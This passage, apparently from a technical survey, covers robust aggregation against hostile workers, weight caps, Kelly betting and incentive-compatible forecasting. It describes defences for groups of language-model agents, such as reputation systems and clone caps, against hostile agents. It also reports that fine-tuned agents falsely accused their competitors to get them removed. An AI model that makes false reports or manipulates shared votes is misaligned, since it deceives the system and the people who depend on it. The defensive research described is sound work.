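A high breakdown point does not make a rule useful. As Yin and colleagues point out, a server that always outputs zero is immune to every attack but learns nothing. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures accuracy with a robustness coefficient. This is the largest value, under any attack, of the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. A coefficient of 0.75 means the squared error can be as large as three quarters of the honest variance.

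With n workers, of which f are hostile, no rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f). Suppose seven of ten workers report 0 and three report 1. Any reasonable rule outputs 0, because seven workers agree and at most three are hostile. But the three hostile workers may be among the seven, and the server cannot distinguish three attackers from three honest workers with unusual data. In that case the honest average is 3/7, the squared error is 0.184, and the honest variance is 0.245. The ratio of error to variance is 0.75, which equals f/(n − 2f).

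Bareilles and colleagues give the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although practitioners already preferred it to Krum. MultiKrum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest. For 100 workers, and with MultiKrum averaging as many updates as there are honest workers, their results place the coefficients in these ranges:

| Hostile workers | Lowest possible for any rule | Krum | MultiKrum |
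|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.2 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 2.6 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 2.3 to 10.2 | 3.0 to 7.8 |
| 45 | 4.5 | 8.2 to 32.1 | 4.5 to 32.1 |

All of these rules give much weaker guarantees as the hostile share approaches a half.

Adding machines does not remove the error that hostile ones cause. If each of m machines holds n data points and a fraction α of the machines is hostile, Yin and colleagues prove that for some standard problems no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of (1/√n) × (α + 1/√m). With 10,000 data points on each machine and a tenth of the machines hostile, the error term due to hostile machines is 0.001 for any number of machines. The term due to ordinary sampling error falls from 0.001 with 100 machines to 0.0001 with 10,000. They also show that the trimmed mean achieves the best possible rate in these problems, provided that extreme values are rare enough.

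Without that condition, rules that treat each parameter separately do badly in large models. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees*, a 2022 comparison of such methods, reports that the error of the median and the trimmed mean is √d times the optimum for a model with d parameters, or a thousand times the optimum for a million parameters.

The median can also fail when every worker is honest. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a skewed distribution whose mean is 1.5 and whose median is about 1.26, and more data will not close that gap. They also trained a classifier on images of handwritten digits in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to another, and so on. With median-type rules, the model learned only the two most common of the ten classes, because updates from rare classes looked like outliers. The trimmed mean is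 safer in this respect. In Dong and colleagues' analysis, its error bound falls to zero as the share of hostile workers does, unlike the bounds for Krum and the geometric median, which is a version of the median for whole updates.

### Small pushes that add up

Even if a rule limits the harm in every round, the total harm can keep growing. Suppose ten of a hundred workers are hostile, and the honest updates scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1. Each hostile worker reports a value 1 above the true one, which looks ordinary, so the server includes it. Together, the ten reports shift the average by 0.1. Over 10,000 rounds these shifts add up to 1,000, while the honest workers' random errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 10.

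In training, later updates pull the model partly back, so the attack may cause a lasting error rather than endless drift. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this error is at least on the order of δσ²/μ for any method that does not track which worker sent which update. Here δ is the hostile share, σ² is the variance of the honest updates, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The result covers the median, the trimmed mean and Krum in their usual forms.

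Their remedy is momentum, in which each honest worker sends a running average of its own updates. An average of a hundred independent updates has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a hostile worker that still reports a value 1 too high now stands out by ten standard deviations. The running averages serve as a kind of record of each worker's past updates, although the server never scores anyone. The method also requires the same workers to be hostile throughout, because no algorithm could converge if the hostile workers could change every round.

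Momentum removes only the error that comes from noise. Honest workers may also hold different kinds of data, and their updates then differ however long they average. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that the remaining error is of the order of

κG² / (1 − κB²),

where κ is a bound on the rule's robustness coefficient, G measures how much honest workers disagree when the model is at its best, and B measures how much their disagreement grows with the size of the average update. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a better analysis could not reduce this error. With 30% hostile workers κ is at least 0.75, and the expression is then 0.75G² if B is 0 and 3G² if B is 1. A server with its own clean data could instead check each update against that data, but Ruan and colleagues point out that such data is often unavailable.

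Dong and colleagues give an example in which regret keeps growing under a robust rule, the geometric median. Two honest participants have losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)², so the best joint choice of w is 0. The system starts at 1, and a hostile third participant reports 1 in every round. The first honest participant also reports 1, its own optimum. Because two of the three reports are 1, the geometric median stays at 1. The average honest loss is then 1 a round instead of ½, so regret grows by ½ a round. They prove that if an adversary also chooses the losses, regret proportional to the number of rounds, T, is unavoidable for a wide class of robust rules. If the honest losses are instead independent draws from one distribution, adding momentum reduces regret to the order of √T.

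### Caps on weight

A learner that weights its components by their records can also directly limit each component's influence on a decision, by capping every weight at 1/m. With a cap of one fifth, a component can add at most −ln(0.8), or 0.22 nats, to the learner's log loss in any round, compared with the 11.5 nats that A could add under fixed share.

The drawback is that a cap of 1/m on each component's weight forces the learner to spread its weight over at least m components. Its loss in each round is therefore at least the average of the m lowest losses. Suppose there are ten components and a cap of 1/5. One component is perfect and the other nine each lose 0.5 a round. The learner can put at most 0.2 of its weight on the perfect component and must put the other 0.8 on the rest, so it loses at least 0.4 a round. After 10,000 rounds it has lost at least 4,000, while an uncapped Hedge learner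 has lost at most 107.

The learner can still match the average of the best m components. If it runs Hedge and uses the standard projection to move excess weight back under the cap, the usual proof shows that its regret relative to that average is at most √(T ln(K/m)/2) for K components over T rounds. With ten components and m = 5, the bound is 59 over 10,000 rounds. The capped learner finds the best five more easily than an uncapped one finds the single best component, but it cannot then favor the best of the five.

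Whether the cap is worthwhile depends on the other components. Suppose the perfect component gets every ordinary round right, then fails on one decision that counts as much as S ordinary rounds. Ignoring the learning period, an uncapped learner loses nothing before that decision and S on it. The capped learner loses 0.4 in each ordinary round and 0.6S on the decision. The cap saves 0.4S on the decision, so it reduces the total loss only if that decision counts for more than all the earlier rounds together.

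If the other nine components lost only 0.1 a round, the cap would add 0.08 to the learner's loss in each earlier round and reduce its loss at the decision by 0.72S. To break even, the decision would then need to matter only a ninth as much as the earlier rounds together. The size of the cap doesn't affect either break-even point. A cap adds less loss when the learner has many good components than when it has only one.

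Taking the median limits each component's influence even more. Suppose ten components always forecast 0.5 and an eleventh always predicts the outcome correctly. The median is 0.5 in every round, so the learner loses 0.5 a round however long the eleventh has been right. If the other ten disagree, the eleventh can move the median between their two middle forecasts, but not beyond them. The same limit protects the learner from a single hostile component. A rule that uses only the current forecasts cannot give a single accurate component more influence than a single hostile one.

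Weighting the median by past performance would give an expert full control of the output once it held more than half the weight, even if it then turned hostile. The Influence Limiter leaves this risk in place because a rater's limit rises with its credit. A fixed limit below one half of the weight removes the risk, but the learner then needs several good components instead of one.

### Language-model agents with records

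Records can protect a system even when most of its components are hostile, which no median can do. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a system called RAPS. Each agent checks the messages it receives, keeps a running estimate of every sender's reliability, and routes its own messages away from agents it distrusts. It also uses reports from other agents, after checking them against its own estimate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, for groups of five agents.

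| Hostile agents out of five | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.9 | 88.2 |
| 1 | 83.7 | 87.6 |
| 2 | 69.3 | 84.3 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 83.0 |

RAPS can exceed the one-half limit because its agents judge the content of each message instead of only comparing it with the others. This result is a measurement and does not prove any limit on the harm. The hostile agents also had the simple task of giving misleading reasoning, so the test is weak evidence about agents that earn trust before attacking.

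Zhang and colleagues designed MiniRep with such agents in mind. It combines each agent's past performance with the quality of its current answer and any signs of manipulation in that answer. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and a much smaller network checks for suspicious behaviour. A bad current answer can therefore reduce an agent's weight before the vote, even if its record is excellent. MiniRep then selects seven of the ten agents and takes a weighted vote.

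MiniRep also caps groups of agents that run on the same underlying model, which Zhang and colleagues call clone groups. For a group of m agents, the limit is

total weight ≤ largest member's weight × (1 + 0.15 × (√m − 1)).

Three equally weighted clones together count at most 1.11 times as much as one of them, and a hundred count 2.35 times as much. An attacker therefore gains little by running many copies of one model, but the cap does nothing against hostile agents that run on different models. It also discounts honest clones, so it helps most when the honest agents run on different models. Suppose seven honest agents share one model and three hostile agents share another. By the formula alone, the hostile agents win if each has about 12% more weight than an honest one. Without the cap, each would need 133% more. If the honest agents ran on seven different models, each hostile agent would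 need more than six times the weight of an honest one.

The tests used ten agents, three of them hostile, and compared MiniRep with seven other methods, including majority voting and four reputation systems. For each of three sets of 100 tasks, Zhang and colleagues tried 112 combinations of attack, choice of hostile agents and mix of models. The table shows average scores in percent.

| Task | Best baseline, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best baseline, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
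|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Python programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |
| Labelling emotions, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Labelling emotions, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |

In mathematics, MiniRep beat every other method in 84 of the 112 combinations. But it was 7.5 points ahead without an attack, and attacks lowered its score by 4.8 points, about the same as the gap between the two baseline figures. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from choosing better answers in general. On programming tasks where hostile agents first built up a good record, with seven agents on stronger models and three on weaker ones, MiniRep beat the best baseline by one to three points in five of eight cases and tied in two.

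Zhang and colleagues do not prove a limit on the damage, and their main comparison does not isolate the effect of the clone cap, because MiniRep also screens current answers before voting and the baselines did not. All methods worked from the same stored answers with no rounds of debate, so hostile agents could not persuade the others. MiniRep's detector can flag at most 30% of the agents on each task, which matches the hostile share in the tests, but a real operator would not know that share.

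### Limiting what a report can do

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) prove a limit on false reports among agents that compete for rewards and can report one another for breaking rules. If every reported agent is removed, hostile agents use false reports to eliminate their competitors. Agents that Ye and Steinhardt had trained on bad medical advice and insecure code did this too, although nothing in that training concerned reporting.

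Under their rule RepVote, a report cannot remove anyone directly. It adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and when that score reaches 2/3, a small language model checks the accused agent's conduct. An agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reputation of

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer starts at 2/3, so its first report is enough to trigger a check. To keep that power, an agent needs two confirmed reports for every false one. It can therefore make a third of its reports false indefinitely.

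A second rule, EscRepVote, penalizes each false report more than the last. It replaces f in the denominator with a sum to which the first false report adds 3, the second 6, the third 9, and so on. To stay at 2/3 after f false reports, an agent needs 3f(f + 1) confirmed ones. Ye and Steinhardt prove that, for an agent to stay at 2/3, the number of false reports it can make among N reports falls from about N/3 to about √(N/3).

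| Total reports by one agent | False reports, RepVote | False reports, fixed triple penalty | False reports, EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 42 | 9 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 4,285 | 99 |

The proof assumes that the checks are always right and covers only one agent, not several agents whose reports add up to a high suspicion score. Fake identities also weaken the result. By the same formula, an attacker who divides 30,000 reports among a hundred accounts can make nine false reports from each, or 900 in all, instead of 99 from a single account. Dividing them gains nothing under RepVote, where the limit on false reports is proportional to the number of reports.

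Ye and Steinhardt tested the rules in simulations of social-media marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery, with half the agents hostile. Their score compares how quickly a rule removes rule-breakers with how quickly it removes innocent agents, and random removal scores 1. Removing every reported agent scored below 1 in five of twelve settings. A harsher rule, which also removes any agent whose report fails the check, scored between 0.72 and 6.83, because it punishes honest mistakes as severely as deliberate abuse. EscRepVote scored between 1.77 and 4.47. It came first or second in eleven settings and third in the other, 0.13 behind the best rule.

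## Whether caps shut out good components or reward gambling

Critics argue that loss caps shut out informed components along with bad ones. A component that can lose only its stake may lose it through bad luck or overconfidence, and the learner then loses that component's information. Defenders reply that such components bet too much. A second worry is that caps reward gambling, because a component can lose little and win a lot.

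### Losing a stake through bad luck

Suppose a trader wins an even bet 55% of the time and always bets one unit. Let r be the chance that it ever falls one unit below its current position. It either loses at once, with probability 0.45, or wins and then has to fall two units, so r = 0.45 + 0.55r². The relevant solution is r = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. To go broke from b units, it has to fall one unit b times, so the chance of ruin is (0.45/0.55)^b.

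| Starting stake | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|
| 5 units | 37% |
| 10 units | 13% |
| 20 units | 2% |

A trader that loses a one-off stake cannot return. If every newcomer started with five units, more than a third of the traders with this edge would go bankrupt. Larger stakes reduce this risk but also let hostile traders lose more. Logical induction enters each trader at many budgets, which makes it likely that at least one copy survives.

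A trader who stakes a share of its wealth, instead of a fixed amount, never quite reaches zero. The Kelly criterion sets that share. For a trader who believes the probability is p when the market price is m, and p is higher, the share is

(p − m) / (1 − m).

At a price of 50%, a trader that believes the probability is 55% stakes 10% of its wealth. Each win multiplies its wealth by 1.1 and each loss by 0.9. If its belief is correct, its log wealth grows by an average of 0.005 nats a round, so after a thousand rounds its wealth has typically multiplied by about 150.

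Under log loss, the learner's update automatically computes Kelly bets from the forecasts, so traders risk ruin from one-unit bets only where they choose their own bet sizes. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that if only some traders in a market use Kelly betting, one of them may gain wealth despite having a worse record than the others. They suggest offering Kelly betting as an explicit option.

A component with correct probabilities can still lose wealth through bad luck, but large losses are unlikely. The expected value of 1/wealth for such a component stays constant from round to round, so the chance of its wealth ever falling to a fraction x of its starting stake is at most x. For example, it has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its stake.

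Falls from a component's peak are much more common. By a standard approximation, the trader with the 55% edge drops to a tenth of its previous peak after about 1,500 rounds on average. A rule that permanently expelled components after such a fall would eventually expel this trader too. Fixed share avoids this because it lets components recover.

### Why overconfidence costs an informed component its influence

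Now suppose the component has the same information but estimates the chance at 62.5% when it is really 55%. Using the Kelly formula, it stakes 25% of its wealth, so each win multiplies its wealth by 1.25 and each loss by 0.75. Its log wealth falls by an average of 0.0067 nats a round, so after a thousand rounds it typically has less than 1/800 of its starting wealth.

Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, give the general formula:

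growth = D(truth, market) − D(truth, component).

Here D(a, b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra log loss from forecasting b when a is correct. In the example, the market's error is 0.0050 nats and the component's is 0.0117, and the difference is the loss of 0.0067. A component loses influence whenever its forecasts are further from the truth than the price is, even if it has information the market lacks. Growth is almost zero if the component forecasts 60%, which makes its bet twice the correct size. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) makes the same point about Kelly betting, that overestimating one's edge quickly becomes expensive.

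The component's own beliefs do not predict this. In *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets*, Abernethy and colleagues (2014) prove that a trader with a limited budget can expect, under its own belief, to profit whenever that belief differs from the price. They note that the result extends to real outcomes only if traders form their beliefs optimally. Under its own beliefs, the overconfident component's expected growth is 0.032 nats a round, six times the calibrated component's expected growth.

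The learner is right to give little weight to a forecast of 62.5% taken literally, because 50% would be closer to the truth. But a learner that adjusted 62.5% to 55% would gain 0.005 nats a round. The component loses its influence because the update uses its forecasts without correcting them.

### Language models as bettors

*JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 language models on 324 Japanese horse races without showing them the odds. The strongest model beat a statistical baseline fitted to 20,730 races. But every model lost money on average when it bet on its top pick using Kelly stakes capped at 1% of its funds per race.

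Bet sizing can't fully explain the losses, because every model also lost money at equal stakes. Fees account for part of them, since the racing authority keeps about 20% of all stakes. Without this deduction, payouts would be a quarter larger and the top-ranked model's 7.8% loss at equal stakes would be a gain of about 15%, although 324 races are too few to rule out luck.

Log scores avoid the problem of fees. The top-ranked model beat a uniform forecast by 0.52 nats a race, while the closing odds beat the uniform forecast by 0.76. If the model had placed Kelly bets on its whole forecast at those odds, with no fee, it would have lost about 0.23 nats a race, leaving it with a tenth of its stake after ten races. A learner that combined the model with the market, taking both forecasts as stated, would soon give the model almost no weight.

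Xie and colleagues also compared nine models in more detail and found that all of them overestimated how often their Kelly selections won. One likely reason is that Kelly betting picks horses that the model thinks have a better chance than the market does, and the model has overrated some of these. A component may therefore be well calibrated across all its forecasts and still overconfident in the ones it bets on.

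Grady and colleagues found similar losses when models chose their own bets over a season of English football. The best model lost 8% on average, three of 25 runs ended in profit, and several ended in ruin. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% made it harder to profit. Both benchmarks were severe tests because the models faced well-informed prices. The same models would have had more influence in a learner whose other components were weaker.

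### Betting less and correcting forecasts

The simplest remedy is to stake a fraction of the Kelly amount, which is equivalent to moving the forecast towards the market price. The table shows average growth in nats per round when the true chance is 55% and the price is 50%.

| Share of the Kelly amount staked | Component says 55% | Component says 62.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0050 | −0.0067 |
| 80% | 0.0048 | −0.0001 |
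| 50% | 0.0038 | 0.0047 |
| 40% | 0.0032 | 0.0050 |
| 20% | 0.0018 | 0.0038 |

If both components halve their stakes, the calibrated one grows three-quarters as fast as before, while the overconfident one stops shrinking and grows at nearly its maximum rate. This supports the defenders of caps, because a modest correction lets an informed but overconfident component gain influence under the same cap.

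If every component bets cautiously, however, the learner gives less weight to older outcomes. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs who each staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. The price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency of the event had settled. It behaved like an average of past outcomes in which each round counted 4% less than the next, so it depended mainly on the last few dozen rounds. With full Kelly stakes, the price reflected the outcomes of all past rounds.

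Nobody knows the right fraction in advance, so the learner can divide a component's stake equally among five copies that bet, say, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the Kelly amount. This leaves the combined stake and the damage cap unchanged. The best copy starts with a fifth of the original stake, so it must grow by an extra ln 5, or 1.6 nats, to take over. In the example, that would take about 320 rounds. Giving the copies larger budgets would not help, because an overconfident Kelly bettor's wealth shrinks at the same rate however much it has.

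Beygelzimer and colleagues propose a similar method for a trader who wants to learn its own fraction. The trader starts with half its weight on its own forecast and half on the market's, then shifts weight according to the two forecasts' records. It can lose at most half its wealth this way. They point out that deferring to the crowd is often sensible, citing an online prediction contest in which the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

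Toned-down copies fix forecasts that are too far from the market price, but they don't fix a component that is overconfident about rain and underconfident about dry weather. To fix that, the learner has to recalibrate by learning from past results how often events happen at each stated probability. Grady and colleagues describe how Bill Benter, a professional gambler in Hong Kong, combined his own model's probabilities with those implied by the public's bets. He also staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

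Recalibration takes time when the edge is small. Evidence that the true chance is 55% rather than 50% accumulates at 0.005 nats a round, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 600 rounds. Over those rounds, a component that bets on an uncorrected forecast of 62.5% would lose 4 nats, leaving less than a fiftieth of its stake. The learner can avoid this by entering the recalibrated forecasts as a separate component from the start. The usual damage cap also covers that component, even if a hostile source gains a favourable correction and then exploits it.

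The evidence on recalibration is mixed. When Xie and colleagues let models revise their prediction programs after each race day, seven improved by correcting overconfidence. Three got worse because they overreacted to noise or unrepresentative early samples, and none of the strongest changed significantly. *Conformal Kelly* (2026) reports an investing case where forecast ranges had the right average coverage but did not bring the economic gains one might expect.

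### Small budgets in prediction markets

Budgets create another difficulty when components trade directly instead of submitting forecasts. In the market that Abernethy and colleagues study, a trader who can afford only a tenth of the cost of moving the price to its belief moves the market a tenth of the way, measured in shares outstanding. The price itself may move by a different proportion. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) shows that in some markets a range of beliefs can lead budget-limited traders to make the same report. Knowing every trader's budget is then not enough to recover what a trader believed. A learner that collects the full forecast and limits its influence afterwards keeps that information.

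Repeated trading reduces the problem. In simulations for *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025), a series of traders with limited budgets still brought the market to their belief, at a rate proportional to the budget.

A group of small traders can also move a price further than any one of them could alone. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) proves that two traders with the same belief have the same effect as one trader with their combined budget under a generalization of the widely used logarithmic pricing rule, given a condition on the payoffs. This doesn't hold for the quadratic rule. Where it does hold, a hundred informed traders with $1 each can move the price as far as one with $100. A hundred fake accounts can do the same, so the designer still has to limit their combined budget.

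Kutty and Sami can bound the information wasted from honest components only by assuming that the variance of an honest component's gains stays below a fixed multiple of its expected gain. For the calibrated component in the example, the variance is about twice the expected gain, which is the ratio they expect for small bets. The overconfident component has a negative expected gain, so it can't meet this condition and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

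### When components want influence

A component may gain more influence on average by misreporting its probabilities. Suppose a component with a very small weight estimates a 55% chance of rain, while the rest of the learner estimates 50%. If it reports 55%, Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by 1.1 if it rains and by 0.9 if it doesn't, for an average of 1.01 by its own estimate. If it reports 100%, its weight doubles or falls to zero, for an average of 1.1.

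Over ten rounds, honest reports raise a component's expected weight by about 10%, while all-or-nothing reports multiply it by 2.6. A component that makes all-or-nothing reports has only a 0.25% chance of surviving all ten rounds, but if it does, it holds 1,024 times its original weight, provided that is still a small share of the total. A component gambles this way if it maximizes its expected weight, but reports honestly if it maximizes the expected logarithm of its weight.

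The damage cap still limits the harm a gambling component can do. The larger problem is that the learner never uses the component's knowledge, because the component loses all its weight after its first mistake.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, identify which weight updates give experts no reason to misreport their beliefs. They assume each expert wants to maximize its expected weight before rescaling. Honesty is then optimal exactly when the factor that multiplies the weight is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when the report equals the belief. Bayes' rule fails this test because it multiplies each weight by the probability the expert gave to the outcome. That probability is one minus the distance between forecast and outcome, and this distance is their main example of a loss that encourages lying.

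Under this absolute loss, an expert who believes an event is 49% likely minimizes their expected loss by reporting 0. If a second expert is certain the event will happen, the learner receives reports of 0 and 1 and has to break a tie, even though the experts' average belief is 74.5%.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers compare the learner's total loss with that of the best expert, judged by its true beliefs. For a learner that makes a definite yes-or-no prediction each round, the long-run results are:

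| Experts and update | Learner's loss as a multiple of the best expert's |
|---|---|
| Honest experts, standard update | at most 2 |
| Selfish experts, standard update | 4 or more in the worst case |
| Selfish experts, update based on the spherical scoring rule | at most 3.41 |

The spherical rule makes honesty optimal, but no honest update of this kind can bring the multiple back to 2. If the learner may randomize, the paper's best honest method achieves a multiple of 2.62, compared with 1 when the experts are already honest. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, no method makes average regret vanish when experts are selfish and the loss is absolute loss.

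With squared error, experts in that model have no incentive to misreport, because the standard multiplicative update already makes honesty optimal. Experts who pool their weights can't gain by lying together either. The incentive to gamble therefore comes largely from how the learner scores forecasts, and a designer can change the scoring without removing the cap.

### A wagering rule that makes honesty optimal

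Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, object that influence depends on an expert's share of the total weight. An expert therefore benefits more from being right when the others are wrong, which can reward lying even under squared error. Suppose two of three experts say that an event is impossible and the third believes it is 50% likely. If the event happens, the other two lose weight, so the third gains more from having reported a higher probability. With a learning rate of one half, its best report is about 53%, though this raises its expected share by only 0.02 percentage points compared with reporting 50%.

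Their solution comes from wagering mechanisms, which let people bet on the quality of their forecasts without ever losing more than they staked. With losses between 0 and 1 and stakes that sum to 1, each expert receives

stake × (1 − own loss + average loss),

where the average gives more weight to experts with larger stakes. The payment can't be negative, and the payments together always equal the stakes. The amount an expert receives falls in a straight line as its own loss rises. Under a proper loss such as squared error, an honest report therefore gives it the highest expected payment.

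Treating each expert's whole share of the weight as its stake doesn't work. If an expert with 10% of the weight is completely wrong while everyone else is right, its share drops to 1%, and a second such round leaves it with 0.01%. An expert can get back at most twice its stake each round, so it then needs many rounds to recover, which is an extreme case of what the critics complain about.

Freeman and colleagues therefore let experts stake only a fraction η of their share each round:

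new share = share × (1 − η × (own loss − average loss)).

With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.015, and an expert that makes the same complete error loses 1.4% of its share instead of 90%. The regret is at most 2√(T ln K), or about 303, compared with 107 for Hedge, the standard method. The rule makes honesty optimal, never takes more than an expert's stake, and has regret of the same order as Hedge's.

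It also removes the gain from all-or-nothing reports. The component that estimates a 55% chance of rain has an expected squared error of 0.2475 if it reports 55% and 0.45 if it reports 100%. If the others all report 50%, their expected error is 0.25. The component's expected weight therefore rises slightly if it reports its estimate and falls a good deal if it reports 100%.

Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on a public contest's forecasts of 267 American football games. Its regret was almost identical to that of a standard multiplicative rule, though Hedge did better than both. These tests indicate that the rule reduces accuracy only slightly. They provide no evidence that it makes people more honest, because the contestants made their forecasts under a different scoring system.

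*On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) shows that, within a broad class of learners, only updates equivalent to a wagering mechanism with no negative payments and no surplus or deficit make honesty optimal. Freeman and colleagues' guarantee is much weaker under bandit feedback, with a bound of about 6,650 mistakes for ten experts and 10,000 rounds, though in their tests the bandit version came close to matching a standard method.

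### Experts who plan ahead

Freeman and colleagues' guarantee assumes that experts care only about their influence in the next round, but many care more about their final rank. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers a contest in which the better of two forecasters wins a single prize. One believes an event is 80% likely, and her rival reports 90%. If she honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she expects a 20% chance of winning. Reporting more than 90% raises that chance to 80%, because she then wins if the event happens.

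The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results said he had modelled his competitors' likely entries and chosen the submission most likely to win a prize. A learner that always follows the component with the best record runs the same kind of contest in every round.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. In their alternative, one point is awarded by lottery for each event, with better chances for better forecasts, and whoever has the most points at the end wins. The lottery is slow to identify good forecasters because, with n entrants, even a perfect forecaster's chance of winning each point is at most 2/n.

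Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) calculate how slow the lottery is in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*. For a contest that has to pick, from 100 forecasters, one within 0.1 of the best on their accuracy scale with 95% confidence, their bound is about 444,000 events for the lottery and 1,520 for ranking honest forecasters.

They then show that standard learning rules that shift weight smoothly need a number of events of the same order as when experts are honest. Under these rules an expert may gain by exaggerating a little, but any report too far from the expert's belief is worse for that expert than some alternative, whatever the other experts do. Regret measured against the experts' true beliefs is of order √T, even if the experts plan ahead.

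Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give a method that keeps experts exactly honest even when they plan ahead, provided each expert treats the rounds as independent. With N experts and T rounds, its regret is of order √(TN), up to a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, √(TN) is about 3,160, while the usual √(T ln N) is about 260. They suspect that no exactly honest method can do much better. If so, requiring exact honesty is a poor choice for systems open to fake identities, because the regret bound is uninformative until the rounds outnumber the accounts.

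All these results assume that experts want influence for its own sake. A hostile component may give up influence in order to do harm, so the learner still needs the damage cap.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

A researcher could test whether caps shut out useful knowledge by using forecasts like those Xie and colleagues collected. The models would have to forecast without seeing the odds, because Xie and colleagues found that models shown the odds converged on the market price. The researcher could then combine each model with the closing odds in three ways: at face value, with toned-down copies, and with the best correction chosen in hindsight. If the copies captured most of the improvement available in hindsight, bet sizing would be the main problem. If they captured little, the critics would be right that the learner was shutting out useful information. If even the hindsight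 correction failed to improve on the odds, the learner would lose nothing by ignoring the models.

Testing for gambling requires components that can respond to the rules. Researchers could give language-model agents the same information and train them to maximize their expected weight, some under Bayes' rule and others under Freeman and colleagues' wagering rule. If the theory is right, the agents under Bayes' rule will learn to claim certainty, while those under the wagering rule will report probabilities close to the observed frequencies.

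## Whether caps hold when the feedback is false

Every cap that relies on a component's record assumes that the record is true. But feedback can be faked, as when a shop pays for good reviews of itself and bad reviews of its rivals. False feedback can give a clean record to a component that keeps doing harm and a poor record to one that is always right.

No method can handle unlimited false feedback, because an attacker who controls all the feedback can make any component look perfect. Researchers therefore give the attacker a budget, C, and work out how the learner's true loss grows with C. That growth depends on whether the budget covers each round or each component.

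### A budget on the largest error in each round

Amir and colleagues limit the total error in the feedback to C, counting only the largest error in any component's record each round. Falsifying ten records in the same round therefore uses no more of C than falsifying one. The true losses are random draws, and the best component's average loss is at least Δ lower than any other's.

Under this budget, true regret can exceed recorded regret by at most 2C. The learner's loss in each round is a weighted average of the components' losses, so the error in its recorded loss is at most the largest error in any component's recorded loss that round. Over the whole game, the learner's recorded loss can therefore be wrong by at most C, and the best component's by up to another C. Amir and colleagues prove that a version of Hedge with a falling learning rate has regret of order log K/Δ + C for K components,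 without knowing C in advance.

An extra loss of order C is unavoidable. In an example by Amir and colleagues, one of two components is always right and the other always wrong, but the attacker reports a loss of zero for both in the first C rounds. The learner can only guess in those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

The damage from false feedback also depends on how the learner applies a falling learning rate. It can apply the current rate to each component's whole record, or it can multiply each loss by the rate in force when that loss arrived. Suppose two components have true average losses of 0.45 and 0.55, and for the first 100 rounds an attacker reports a loss of 1 for the better one and 0 for the worse one. With the first method, the worse component gains a false lead of 100, which true feedback then reduces by 0.1 a round. The two records become equal after about 1,100 rounds,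 and by then the learner has lost about 110 more than if it had followed the better component throughout.

With the second method, early losses permanently count more than later ones. If the rate in round t is proportional to 1/√t, the better component needs about 10,600 rounds to catch up, and the learner loses about 1,060. Amir and colleagues prove that the second method's regret can be of order C/Δ or worse. In their simulations, the second method did better than the first when the feedback was true and much worse when it was false.

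All of this assumes that only the learner's observations are false. If the attacker changes the components' actual predictions, the altered losses are real, and the learner should be judged on them. *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) shows that the added regret in that case grows only with the square root of C, but that the bound of Amir and colleagues is still the right one when only the observations are false.

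### A separate budget for each component

An attacker may be able to falsify each component's record separately. In *Online Learning with Nasty Experts*, Papagiannis, Szpankowski and Wu let each component's recorded losses differ from its true losses by up to C in total. The true losses no longer have to be random, but one component must be perfect.

This lets the attacker falsify many more records. With 16 components and a C of 100, the attacker can falsify a different record in each round for 1,600 rounds. Under Amir and colleagues' definition, the same attack would use up a budget of 1,600.

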